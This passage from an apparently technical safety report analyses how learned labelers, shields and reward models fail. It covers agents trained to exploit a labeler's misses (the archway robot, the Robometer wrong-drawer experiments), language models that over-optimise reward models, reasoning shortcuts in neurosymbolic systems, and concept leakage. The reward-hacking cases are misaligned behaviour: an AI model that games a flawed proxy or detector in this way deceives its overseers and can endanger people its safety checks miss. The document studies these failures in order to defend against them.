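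| Cost of caution | The shield blocks actions during the run, and the agent can get stuck | The analysis excludes environments in advance, and blocks nothing during the run |

Engineers can establish conformal coverage from a few hundred images, but nobody has yet shown how to turn that coverage into a guarantee that a whole run is safe. A contract gives that guarantee if every reading stays inside it, which no finite sample can show. Raising the coverage towards 100% or widening the contract brings each closer to what a safety proof needs, but the machine then does less. A shield whose sets contain every state blocks nearly every action, and a proof that uses a contract wide enough for thick fog may not establish safety anywhere.

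A contract also moves part of the labeling problem to whoever decides when the machine may operate. The landing aircraft is cleared for certain combinations of light and sun, so someone has to check that current conditions are among them. That can be done with a light meter and an almanac, which is far easier than finding a runway in an image. However, the check covers only the listed factors. Miao and colleagues assume that experts will name the ones that matter, but the experts might miss some, such as sunlight reflecting off a wet runway.

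## When the agent's own behaviour changes the error rate

A miss rate belongs to a labeler and a particular mix of hazards. Suppose hazards come in several kinds x, such as a pedestrian in daylight or someone standing in a dark doorway. If the labeler misses hazards of kind x with probability m(x), its overall miss rate is

m = Σ d(x) · m(x),

where d(x) is the share of hazards that are of kind x. The weather changes d, as it did on the bright and dark taxiways. The agent changes it too, because its policy decides where it goes and so which hazards it meets. Further training can therefore raise m even though the labeler stays exactly the same.

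Suppose the delivery robot's route follows a busy street and ends with a choice between a front gate and a dark archway, which is slightly shorter. The labeler detects everyone in the street and nobody in the archway. During testing, the robot uses the archway on one trip in 50. Of every 1,000 people who get in its way, 999 are in the street and one is in the archway, so the miss rate is 0.1%. The company then trains the robot further, with a bonus for speed and a penalty whenever the labels show that it failed to stop for someone. The archway saves time and never brings a penalty, so the robot learns to use it on every trip. It now meets 50 people in the archway for every 999 in the street, and the miss rate is

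50 / (50 + 999) ≈ 4.8%.

At about 100 hazards a day, the robot used to miss one person every ten days, and now it misses five a day.

Dalrymple and colleagues advise developers to assume that the distribution will shift, since powerful AI is likely to create new situations. People may also adapt to the machine. If human drivers become more aggressive as they get used to self-driving cars, a record of a million safe miles may no longer predict how safe the next million will be.

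### Four premises

The argument that training will seek out a labeler's errors needs four premises:

1. The labeler reports "safe" in some unsafe states.
2. Some of these states pay better than what the agent does now.
3. The agent visits them often enough during training to find this out.
4. Training then makes it visit them more often, which raises the miss rate above the tested one.

A learned labeler probably has some misses, and no finite test can show that it has none. A shield doesn't remove them, because it relies on the same labels, and it can create an incentive to exploit them. If the shield stops the robot whenever the labeler detects a person, only detected people slow it down, so a robot rewarded only for speed would still do better in the archway.

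The agent often gets no extra reward from the labeler's errors. If the route through the archway were longer than the route through the gate, training for speed would not favour it. A confusion matrix can't show whether training favours the errors, because it doesn't record how much reward the agent gets where they occur. Designers can also base the reward on something other than the labeler's output. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, the agent received the labeler's output as an input, but the training reward came from the true labels. A mining robot that delivers pyrite gets no reward, however confident the labeler is that it has found gold. Such an agent can still act on a wrong label, but it isn't rewarded for seeking one out.

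Dalrymple and colleagues want to reduce the incentive through the specification. They rule out safety specifications with unbounded evaluations of the world, because an agent must be able to satisfy the specification completely to "relieve optimisation pressure". A robot told to "deliver as many parcels as possible" always has a reason to save another ten seconds, but a robot told to "deliver today's 40 parcels by six o'clock" doesn't if it can finish by five using the front gate.

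This works only if the agent can reach the target safely. If the robot can meet the deadline only by using the archway, the bounded goal still gives it an incentive to go there. And if the specification contains a learned predicate, the agent may violate the specification even when the labels show it as fully satisfied. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves warn that a proxy for "harm" can match people's judgment in normal situations but stop matching it once a system optimizes for the proxy, a pattern known as Goodhart's law.

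Training also can't reward the agent for visiting a state it never reaches. If the robot trains for 5,000 episodes with one hazard in each, and the labeler misses 0.1% of hazards under the robot's initial behaviour, the robot would encounter about five misses in the whole run at that rate. That may be too few to change its behaviour, but a longer run would expose it to more.

People can deliberately search for the labeler's errors, so the agent doesn't have to find them itself. An average miss rate offers little protection against someone who picks inputs the labeler gets wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users got around its safety measures within a day. Protecting against such people requires a bound that holds even for the worst input. A later section covers attempts to prove where text classifiers have gaps.

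### What happens when researchers train against a learned judge

Much of the early evidence comes from language models, which developers often train against a *reward model*, a network that predicts how much people would like an answer. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes work by Leo Gao and colleagues showing that the gap between the learned score and the true one grows predictably as training continues. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model trained against a scoring rubric at first improved on both the training score and a more trusted score, based on health questions of a different type. The trusted score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and then fell, while the training score kept rising to 72%. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. The language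 model trained against it then apologized persistently, and training collapsed.

A robotics experiment shows the effect on a labeler's errors more directly. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward came from Robometer, a model that takes eight video frames and outputs the probability that the robot has done its task. The researchers read the true outcome from the simulator, which Robometer had no access to. They also trained copies of the same robot on the true outcome, and others on a corrected version of Robometer's score. The figures below combine the starting rates with the average changes over several training runs:

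| | Before training | Trained on Robometer | Trained on the true outcome | Trained on corrected Robometer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the right drawer | 17% | 27% | 31% | 31% |
| Failed by opening the wrong drawer | 14% | 25% | 16% | 16% |
| Failed in another way | 69% | 48% | 53% | 53% |
| Wrong drawer as a share of all failures | 17% | 34% | 23% | 23% |

Robometer did not change, but the share of failures of the kind it mistakes for success doubled. The share also rose somewhat when the robot trained on the true outcome, because training removed many of the other failures while the robot opened the wrong drawer about as often as before. A miss rate can therefore rise simply because an agent gets better at avoiding the obvious hazards, so the number of misses is worth tracking as well as their share.

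The success rate of the robot trained on Robometer would have satisfied an engineer who checked nothing else. Robometer also looked accurate, since it scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. But in most failures, the robot had made little progress. When the researchers compared successes only with wrong-drawer failures, the figure was 54%, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

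Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for the best policy when training penalises moving away from the starting policy, as it often does. The formula multiplies the starting probability of each run by e^(r/β), where r is the run's score and β is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and, by subtraction, about 0.18 for the rest. If every run had the average score of its kind and β were 0.5, the starting shares of 17%, 14% and 69% would become 30%, 23% and 47%. These shares are close to the measured result, although this β is only illustrative.

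The formula also makes the premise about reward more precise. When the penalty is strong, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is higher than the average over everything it can replace. On the drawer task, it could replace any run the starting policy produced, and those runs averaged 0.32. A mislabeled state can therefore become more common even if it scores lower than good behaviour, as long as it scores above the agent's current average. Capping scores at 1 gave no protection, because the robot's average was still far below the cap.

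The researchers then applied this rule to a second task, in which the robot had to stack a particular cube on a block. Before training, they predicted that the robot would learn to stack the wrong cube in one of three arrangements. The rate of wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and fell to zero in the other two. They also tried the drawer policies on a real arm, with 120 trials for each kind of training. The arm opened the wrong drawer in 8% of trials before training, 24% after training on Robometer and 10% after training on the true outcome.

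This is strong evidence for the mechanism, but it comes from only two tasks, and opening the wrong drawer is not dangerous. The errors were also common from the start, so the experiments don't show whether an agent would find an error as rare as one in a thousand during training.

There is less evidence on classifiers that judge safety directly. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) tests a "hazard critic", a network that judges whether an action is safe. On three simulated tasks, the critic approved between 12.5% and 25.7% of the actions that preceded a violation. The researchers measured these rates while the agent followed its own policy, which is the right condition for measuring them. But the rates also depend on what the agent did after the approved action, and they do not show that training raised the miss rate.

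### Measuring again on the agent's own data

Developers can measure the error rate again in the situations the trained agent now meets and retrain the labeler on them, but training the agent against the new labeler changes the situations again. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports four rounds of this cycle with a small language model. In each round, the model wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts, and a much larger model, standing in for human judges, picked the better answer in each pair. The researchers trained a new reward model on these choices and then trained the language model against it.

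The gap between the learned and the "true" score shrank from round to round. The gains levelled off after three rounds, and a small gap remained after four. The best results came from keeping the data from all earlier rounds and restarting from the original language model each time. Models that had already over-optimized often failed to recover with further training.

Scarbro and colleagues suggested a similar cycle for their conformal shield, but their problem is harder because they want the local guarantee to hold for the most dangerous policy that the shield allows. Engineers would therefore need images from an agent that takes the worst allowed action at every step, which is acceptable only in a simulator.

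Recalibration can also continue while the system runs. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) describes a method that becomes more or less cautious depending on its recent errors, and switches to a fallback policy when the planned action looks too risky. The method bounds the long-run share of steps at which the planned actions violate a constraint. However, the constraint is a threshold on the network's own safety score. If the network gives a high score to an archway with a person in it, the method records no violation and doesn't become more cautious. To catch this kind of error, recalibration needs true labels from another source, such as a bumper sensor or a person who reviews the video.

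### Keeping the labeler out of training

If neither the reward nor the shield uses the labeler during training, the agent gains nothing from the labeler's errors. The robots trained on the true outcome support this, since they opened the wrong drawer about as often as before. But the true outcome is available mainly in simulators, and developers usually train a reward model to avoid the cost of human labels.

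Luo and colleagues corrected the reward after each run by copying the simulator's state, putting every object that the instruction didn't mention back where it started, and having Robometer score new images of the scene. A robot that opened the wrong drawer then got no credit for it. The correction only works in a simulator, but the policies trained with it also did well on the real arm, where they opened the wrong drawer in 11% of trials.

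They also propose a check before training. Engineers run the starting policy, have people or the simulator label the outcomes, and compare the average reward for the bad outcome with the average for the outcomes it could replace. The check's prediction was correct in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of those predictions before training. The check took 120 to 512 runs, compared with 5,040 for one round of training. But it would often miss a rare error. If one run in 1,000 contains the error, there is a 60% chance that 512 runs contain none.

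A labeler can also influence the agent without providing a reward. If a company trains ten versions of the robot and deploys the one with the fewest reported violations, it favours versions whose violations the labeler misses. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a small numerical example in which selecting outputs by a flawed score is enough to lower their true quality.

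### Limiting how far the policy may move

Developers can also keep the new policy close to one whose errors they have already measured. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, start from the fact that records from an old policy can predict the risk of a new one:

expected loss under new policy = average over old records of [π_new(a|x) / π_old(a|x)] · loss,

where x is the situation and a is the action. The old robot used the archway on 2% of trips and the new one uses it on all of them, so every archway trip in the old records counts 50 times and every gate trip counts zero. If somebody recorded what really happened on the old trips, the company can estimate the new risk before the new policy makes a single delivery.

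The method blends the old and new policies. It caps the new probability of each action at β times the old one, then rescales the results to add up to 1. It starts with a cautious β and raises it as long as the estimated risk, plus an allowance for a worst-case next result, stays within the user's tolerance. In one experiment, a small language model proposed sequences for an artificial problem modelled on the design of biological molecules. Without the control, the share of proposals that broke the problem's constraints rose to more than 80%. The method kept that share under control, and moderate limits also improved the best solutions, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts.

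The guarantee needs a starting policy with acceptable true risk, as well as records of true losses, so a labeler's own reports are not enough. It holds on average, not for each situation. It also assumes that the mix of situations stays the same, which is a problem for a robot whose actions determine what it meets next. Engineers could treat a whole trip as one action, but small changes in action probabilities multiply over the trip. Doubling the probability of one action at each of ten steps makes that route 1,024 times as likely.

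*Correlated Proxies* (2024) penalizes changes in how often the agent visits each state, instead of changes in its action probabilities. This improved the true reward in all the environments tested and outperformed the usual penalty on actions.

Such limits help little if the labeler's errors lie close to what the agent already does. Luo and colleagues found that gentler training only slowed the growth of wrong-drawer failures. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes a case where the flawed score is most wrong about an output that is already common. Even a policy that could move only a limited distance from its starting point reached a learned score of 0.87, while its true score fell from 0.31 to 0.04.

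## Right answers from wrong concepts: reasoning shortcuts

In most of the systems described so far, engineers trained the labeler on images whose true labels they knew. Such labels are expensive, and engineers often have only a record of correct final decisions, such as when a car should have stopped. They can train a network on that record and let it learn its own predicates. The network may then make every decision correctly even though its "pedestrian" output doesn't correspond to whether a pedestrian is present.

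### Learning digits from their sums

*Neurosymbolic* systems combine a neural network, which turns raw input into symbols, with a logic program that reasons with those symbols. DeepProbLog, a programming language that Robin Manhaeve and colleagues introduced in 2018, is a well-known early example. Its standard task is to add two handwritten digits. Each training example contains two images and their sum, but not labels for the individual digits. The program already contains the rule of addition, so the network only has to learn to recognize the digits.

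For each image, the network outputs a probability for each of the ten digits. The program then adds up the probabilities of all the pairs that give the right answer:

P(sum = 9) = Σ P(first = a) · P(second = 9 − a), summed over a from 0 to 9.

Suppose the images show a 4 and a 5. The network gives the first a probability of 0.7 of being a 4 and 0.3 of being a 9, and the second 0.9 of being a 5 and 0.1 of being a 0. The pairs (4, 5) and (9, 0) both sum to 9, and they contribute 0.63 and 0.03, for a total of 0.66. Training raises this total, mostly by strengthening the reading that already contributes most. Here that reading is correct, but an untrained network's probabilities are close to random, so it could as easily start out favouring 9 and 0, an error that only other examples can correct.

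*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) shows how severe reasoning shortcuts can be, using a training set of two examples, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. A network that classifies every 4 as a 3, every 5 as a 6, every 3 as a 1 and every 2 as a 4 gets both sums right. In total, 60 mappings do so, because ten ordered pairs of digits add up to 9 and six add up to 5. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 leaves only the intended mapping, because the first sum fixes the 5 and the other digits then follow from it.

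### The visual Sudoku claim

Learning the symbols is harder if the system also has to learn the rules. *SATNet* (2019) introduced a network layer that can learn logical rules from examples, and tested it on visual Sudoku, where the input is a board of handwritten digits and the output is the completed grid. After training on 9,000 puzzles, the system solved 63.2% of new boards, though no one had programmed in the rules. *SATNet* put the best possible result at 74.8%, the chance that a digit reader with 99.2% accuracy reads every filled cell correctly on a board with the average number of them, 36.2. The paper received an honourable mention for best paper at a leading machine learning conference.

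*Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem* (Chang, Flokas and colleagues, 2023; first released in 2020) found that SATNet's training had accidentally included the digit labels. The training error compared the system's output with the completed grid in all 81 cells, including those filled from the start, where the correct output is the digit in the image. The 9,000 puzzles therefore supplied about 326,000 labeled images, and the network learned to read digits from them before the rest of the system learned Sudoku.

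When Chang and colleagues removed these cells from the comparison, accuracy fell to 0% on both training and test boards. When the input was typed digits, the same change made no difference, and the system still solved 97.6% of test boards. The system could therefore learn the rules, but its reading of the digits had depended on the leak. Even with the leak, 8 of the 10 training runs failed completely, and the average accuracy over all ten was 11.9%.

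They also built a much easier test, in which the system only had to read one digit and match it to one of ten outputs. Some configurations did no better than chance, although careful tuning raised accuracy to 99%.

Later systems learned visual Sudoku without the leaked labels. *Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet* (2021) describes a method that first groups the digit images by appearance. It did about as well without the labels as the original system had done with them. *Learning to Solve Constraint Satisfaction Problems with Recurrent Transformer* (2023) reports that a different architecture solved 93.5% of boards, well above the supposed maximum of 74.8%. This is possible because the rules of Sudoku can reveal a misread digit. The same paper reports that the repaired SATNet solved none of the boards in a harder set.

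### Twenty-seven ways to stop correctly

In the Sudoku case, the wrong symbols led to wrong answers, so the failure was visible as soon as the leak was closed. Wrong symbols are harder to notice when they give right answers. Suppose a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and may otherwise go. A network maps the camera image to two concepts, "pedestrian" and "red light", and a fixed rule turns these into a decision. The training images are labeled with the correct decision but not with the concepts.

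Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, gave the first full formal account of what can go wrong. Write g for the true concepts in a scene and β for the rule that turns concepts into a decision. A trained network then amounts to a map α from true concepts to learned ones. The map is a *reasoning shortcut* if

- β(α(g)) = β(g) for every combination g in the training data, and
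- α(g) ≠ g for at least one g.

In other words, every decision is right but at least one concept is wrong. For the car, there are four true situations:

| True situation | Correct decision | Learned concepts that give this decision |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Go | neither |
| Pedestrian only | Stop | pedestrian, red light, or both |
| Red light only | Stop | pedestrian, red light, or both |
| Pedestrian and red light | Stop | pedestrian, red light, or both |

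The first row allows one choice and each of the others allows three, so 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 of the 4⁴ = 256 possible maps give perfect decisions. One of the 27 is the intended map and the other 26 are shortcuts. One shortcut swaps the two concepts. Another reports a red light whenever there is a reason to stop and never reports a pedestrian.

More footage of these four situations would not help, since all 27 maps already produce the right decision for every image. The shortcuts would also pass a test on new images if the test checked only the decisions. If the training footage never shows a pedestrian and a red light together, the number of maps rises to 36, because nothing constrains the network's output in that situation.

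The logical guarantee still holds despite reasoning shortcuts because, as Marconato, Morettin and colleagues point out, a system that computes its decision from the rule always obeys the rule, whatever its concepts mean. A shortcut does no harm if the only goal is to stop at the right times.

### The same concepts in an ambulance

The harm comes when someone reuses the concepts. In an example from the 2023 paper, the car's network is used in an autonomous ambulance, which may pass a red light in an emergency if no pedestrian is present. Suppose the network confuses red lights with pedestrians and vice versa, and a woman is crossing the road under a green light. The network outputs a red light and no pedestrian, so the ambulance drives at her. The system's explanation would be that the ambulance is allowed to pass a red light.

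Of the 27 maps, 15 send the ambulance at a pedestrian in at least one of the four situations. Another 8 never do this but make the ambulance wait at red lights when nobody is crossing. The remaining 4 get every emergency decision right.

Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, tested this with computer-generated street scenes. They trained five kinds of model to choose a car's permitted actions under ordinary traffic rules, then switched to the ambulance's rules. The F1 scores below combine the share of a model's positive reports that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and a perfect score is 1.

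| Model | Actions, ordinary rules | Concepts | Actions, ambulance rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Logic Tensor Networks (rules as a training penalty) | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Concept bottleneck model, with some concept labels | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Plain neural network | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Network built on CLIP, a pretrained image model | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.81 |

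Every model did worse under the new rules. The model built on CLIP had the lowest concept score but the smallest drop, so the concept scores do not predict how much worse a model does. For the last two models, the researchers also had to extract the concepts after training, using a method that adds noise.

In one version of the digit-addition task, each training pair had either two even digits or two odd ones. DeepProbLog scored 0.94 on the sums but 0.06 on the digits, and it used only about half of the ten digit symbols. An engineer who checked only the sums would have wrongly concluded that the system recognized the digits.

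### When only the intended meaning fits

Theorems about recovering the intended concepts assume that the image determines the true concepts, the true concepts determine the answer, and the rule is correct. The case of the child behind the parked van violates the first assumption. Under these assumptions, if the count of shortcuts is zero, a network with perfect answers must have learned the intended concepts. This result covers DeepProbLog and other systems that reason with probabilities, as well as some, but not all, systems that use *fuzzy logic*, in which a statement can be partly true.

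A rule satisfies the condition if it gives a different answer for every combination of concepts. If the car's training labels distinguished "stop for a pedestrian" from "stop for a red light" and "stop for both", only the intended map would remain. Most safety rules, however, give the same instruction for many different hazards.

Restricting the network can make up for a weak rule. Suppose one part of the network computes "pedestrian" only from the pavement and crossing, and another computes "red light" only from the traffic signal. Consider what each part must do:

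1. When both regions are clear, the car must go, so neither part may report anything.
2. When there is only a pedestrian, the signal region looks the same as before, so that part still reports nothing. The pedestrian part must therefore report a pedestrian.
3. By the same argument, the signal part must report a red light when there is one.

This leaves only the intended map, even if the training footage never shows both hazards together. However, each part must be restricted to its own region of the image. If each part receives the whole image, the two could each detect the other's hazard, and the decisions would still be perfect with the concepts swapped.

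If the same network reads each image separately, a complete training set for digit addition fixes how it reads every digit, because two images of the same digit d sum to 2d, which is different for every d. But "exclusive or" is true only when two bits differ, so a pair of zeros and a pair of ones both give "false". A network that reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0 therefore still gets every answer right.

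These results concern perfect answers, but real systems are only nearly perfect. For the addition task, the 2026 introduction reports a bound that allows a digit error rate as large as a constant times the square root of the error rate on the sums. If one sum in 10,000 is wrong, the digit error rate could be on the order of one in 100. With k images per answer, the square root becomes the k-th root. A tiny error rate on final decisions is therefore weak evidence of a tiny error rate on predicates, even where no shortcut exists.

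### Counting shortcuts before training

Shortcuts depend on the rule and on which combinations occur in the data, so engineers can look for them before training. Bortolotti and colleagues provide a program that writes the conditions on the map as a logical formula and counts its solutions. When the training data contains all combinations of three facts, the program finds 6 possible maps for "and" and 24 for "exclusive or". With only one training example, the count for "exclusive or" rises to 192. The program assumes that the network handles each concept separately, because the full count would be too large to compute.

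Checking whether any two concepts can be swapped is not enough to rule out reasoning shortcuts. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) constructs a case where no swap of two values fits the rules but a longer cycle does. Rock, paper, scissors has the same structure. If a network learns the three hand shapes only from who won, it cannot swap rock and paper, because it would then predict that rock beats paper. But it can read rock as paper, paper as scissors and scissors as rock and still name the right winner every time.

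### What the remedies remove

The known remedies change the rule, the training data, the training objective or the network's architecture. Their effects on the 27 maps for the car differ a good deal:

| Addition to the basic training | Maps left |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 27 |
| The network must give different outputs for different situations | 6 |
| Correct ambulance decisions, in all four situations | 4 |
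| "Pedestrian" labels on all images | 4 |
| Each concept depends on one true concept, from anywhere in the image | 2 |
| Each concept depends only on its own region | 1 |
| Labels for both concepts on all images | 1 |

Direct concept labels are the most reliable remedy, but in principle every combination of concepts needs them. A standard dashcam dataset has 16,082 training images, while its 21 yes-or-no concepts make about two million combinations before excluding impossible ones. In the benchmark by Bortolotti and colleagues, a model that received 100 labeled examples covering four of the ten digits scored 0.44 on digits, compared with 0.06 for DeepProbLog without labels. The two models also differ in design, so the labels may not explain the whole gap.

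*Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) reduces the labeling needed by using only a few labeled examples of each concept as reference points. The network classifies a new image by its distance from these examples. In theory, this removes as many shortcuts as full labeling, provided that images of the same concept form a distinct cluster inside the network.

Training on several tasks at once helps because a map has to satisfy all of their rules. With ambulance decisions included, all four remaining maps report pedestrians correctly and differ only in whether they report a red light when a pedestrian is also present. A third task would have to settle that. The choice of tasks matters, and their effect is easy to overestimate. In the example with 4 + 5 and 3 + 2 from Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, learning the products as well as the sums reduces the 60 readings to 4. They state that this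 removes every shortcut, but a network that reads 4 as 5 and 5 as 4 still gets both the sum 9 and the product 20.

Separate processing is easy when the input comes in separate pieces, as with two digit images. In a street scene, the pedestrian and the traffic signal must first be found, usually by another trained network that makes its own errors. Forcing different situations to produce different outputs usually means training the network to reconstruct its input, which is impractical for real street images. It also doesn't stop the network from swapping pedestrians and red lights.

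*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) reports that tying each network output to exactly one logical statement significantly reduces shortcuts on variants of the digit tasks. But according to the 2026 introduction, researchers have tried four kinds of remedy on the realistic images in the dashcam collection, including concept labels and reference examples, and none prevented every shortcut.

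Large pretrained models could label concepts with little human effort, and they have probably learned to separate many everyday concepts because they were trained on huge numbers of captioned images. But they still misidentify some basic visual concepts, so their labels add errors to the training data.

### Networks that report their own ambiguity

Where a shortcut cannot be removed, the network can at least be uncertain about the concepts it affects, but ordinary training makes it overconfident. Suppose a pedestrian is in the road, and the training data do not determine whether the network should represent her as "pedestrian" or "red light", because the car must stop for either. A well-calibrated network would give each concept a probability of 0.5. Most neurosymbolic systems treat the two as independent, so the probability that neither is present is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the car stops with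 a probability of only 0.75. Training penalizes this until at least one concept reaches a probability of 1, so the network becomes certain of a concept that the data did not determine.

*bears* trains several networks to assign different meanings to the concepts while still getting the answers right. One network may label every hazard a pedestrian and another may label every hazard a red light, so their average is about 0.5 for both concepts. The networks all give the same output for green lights, because the car may go only when the light is green, so their average for that concept stays close to 0 or 1. In published tests, 5 to 10 networks were enough, and the method identified the affected concepts better than other ways of estimating uncertainty.

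The uncertainty also shows which concepts are most worth labeling. Labeling the concepts on which the networks disagreed removed shortcuts with fewer labels than labeling the concepts that a single network was unsure of. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, though, because all the networks may have learned the same shortcut.

### What this means for a shield

Suppose a company wants its delivery robot to stop for people and closed gates. It has no labeled images, only a log of every time a human supervisor stopped the robot. It trains a network on the log to output "person in path" and "gate closed", and builds a shield that stops the robot if either is true. This is the car's rule with a different second hazard, so 27 maps again fit the log perfectly. The robot passes every test of whether it stops when it should.

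The company then lets the robot push gently against a closed gate when no person is in its path. If the network has swapped the two predicates, the robot will stop for gates and push against people. The shield's proof is still valid for the labels, and a runtime monitor that reads the same labels will raise no alarm. The miss rate for "person in path" is 100% when a person is in the path and a closed gate is not, although the company has measured a miss rate of zero for stopping. The accumulated-risk calculations earlier in this report need the miss rate for "person in path", but a log of stops gives only the miss rate for stopping.

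Some shields don't have this problem. Yang and colleagues trained the detectors for their probabilistic logic shields on labeled images, which ties each predicate directly to its name. A shortcut is also harmless if the safety formula never distinguishes between predicates that the training task treated alike. Engineers can check this in advance by listing the maps that fit the training data and testing whether any of them changes the result of the safety formula, as 23 of the 27 maps do in the ambulance example.

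Agents that learn from rewards face the same ambiguity. The 2026 introduction describes an experiment by Elena Umili and colleagues in which an agent had to reach a pickaxe and a gem before going to a door, while always avoiding lava. The agent learned the symbols from rewards that followed the task's automaton. Since the pickaxe and the gem play the same role in the task, the agent could swap their symbols without losing reward. The swap did no harm in that task, but it could in a later task that needs only the gem. The researchers found very many such shortcuts in the temporal formulas common in this kind of work.

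The lava plays a distinct role in the task, so the rewards can determine what the lava concept means, but only if the agent sometimes touches lava during training. A shield that works from the start prevents this contact. Records from a well-shielded agent contain few or no violations, so almost any meaning of a predicate such as "collision" would be consistent with them.

A small set of images with true labels quickly exposes the worst shortcuts. If the network has swapped the labels for people and gates, the first labeled image of a person alone in the path reveals it. A shortcut that affects only one combination of hazards, such as a person standing in front of a closed gate, shows up only if the test includes that combination.

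## Concept leakage: when a named concept carries more than its name

In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), the AI researcher Drew McDermott complained about the names his colleagues gave to parts of their programs. He wrote that a programmer who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" is begging the question and is likely to mislead other people, and above all himself. He advised calling the loop something like "G0034" and seeing whether the programmer could still convince anyone that it understood anything.

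The same advice applies to a network output that engineers have named "person in path". If they trained the network only on a log of stops, the name may be wrong, for example because the network swaps people and gates. If they instead train it on images with true labels, and it labels every new image correctly, they have good evidence for the name, but only for the rounded output. Before rounding, the network produces a number between 0 and 1, such as 0.62, and that number can contain more information than whether a person is in the path.

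### Concept bottleneck models

Most research on this problem concerns *concept bottleneck models*, which Koh, Nguyen and colleagues' *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) developed from an older idea. Such a network has two parts. The first, g, takes an input x and outputs one number for each concept on a human-written list. The second, f, computes the final answer from these numbers alone, so the whole model is f(g(x)).

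The researchers built one model to grade arthritis from knee x-rays, using ten concepts that radiologists also use, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. Another identified 200 species of birds from photographs, using 112 yes-or-no concepts such as wing colour. They compared three ways of training the two parts:

- *Independent*: g learns to predict the concepts, and f learns separately to predict the answer from the true concept labels.
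- *Sequential*: g learns first, and f then learns from g's predictions.
- *Joint*: both parts learn at once, and training minimizes the error on the answer plus λ times the error on the concepts.

The weight λ sets how much concept accuracy counts in joint training. Joint training approaches sequential training as λ grows, and the model becomes an ordinary network with concept names attached to some of its neurons as λ approaches zero.

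The design lets a person correct a concept by hand. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image, she can change the bone spur's number, and f recomputes the grade. When Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections, accuracy rose well above that of an ordinary network. The design also helps safety engineers because a formula can refer to the named numbers.

On the birds, the species error rate was about 24% for the independent and sequential models, 19.9% for the joint model, and 17.5% for an ordinary network. Koh and colleagues attribute the joint model's advantage over the independent and sequential models to its freedom to modify the concepts. Its concept error rate was 3.1%, slightly lower than the 3.4% of those two models, so an engineer who checked only concept accuracy would have had no reason to suspect any modification.

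### How a correct score can carry something else

Suppose a model has to tell crows from ravens, and its only concept is "black wings". Both birds have black wings, so the true concept label is always "yes" and doesn't help f tell them apart. But suppose g outputs 0.62 for every crow and 0.51 for every raven. Both scores are above 0.5 and mean "present", so g's concept predictions are 100% accurate. If f learns to answer "crow" whenever the score is above 0.57, it identifies every bird correctly.

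This is *concept leakage*, in which the score contains information beyond what the concept's name stands for. Leakage differs from inaccuracy. The detector for black wings leaks the species even though it is never wrong, whereas a detector that ignores the image and flips a coin is wrong half the time but leaks nothing. A confusion matrix can't reveal leakage because it counts labels after rounding.

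Joint training can favour leakage even when the labels are perfect. Each error here is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. A model without leakage that gives both birds a score of 0.99 has a concept error of 0.01, but f can do no better than chance on the species, so the species error is ln 2, or 0.69. The leaky model has a higher concept error, 0.58 on average, but its species error can be close to zero. With λ = 1, the totals are 0.70 without leakage and about 0.58 with it. With λ = 0.01, which Koh and colleagues used for the birds, they are 0.69 and about 0.006. A leaky model can also have a much lower concept error, since scores of 0.99 and 0.95 separate the species just as well with an average concept error of only 0.03.

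Leakage also makes correction by hand unreliable. When a person confirms that the wings are black, the software has to choose a score that means "yes". It can't use 1, because f usually receives the score on a scale where 1 corresponds to infinity. Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the scores the concept normally takes. In the example, that is 0.62, the score for a crow. So when a user correctly confirms that a raven has black wings, the model's answer changes from right to wrong.

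### The first experiments

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested the knee models by giving them one concept at a time. A single concept shouldn't be enough to grade arthritis well. For comparison, they also predicted the grade from the true value of that one concept. The table shows the root mean square error in the grade, which has four levels:

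| Model | One concept at a time | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| True concept values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

Predicting from the true value of the tenth concept alone gave an error of 0.80. The joint model with only that concept had an error of 0.44, almost as low as with all ten. It must have been using other information from the x-ray, passed through the number labeled as that concept.

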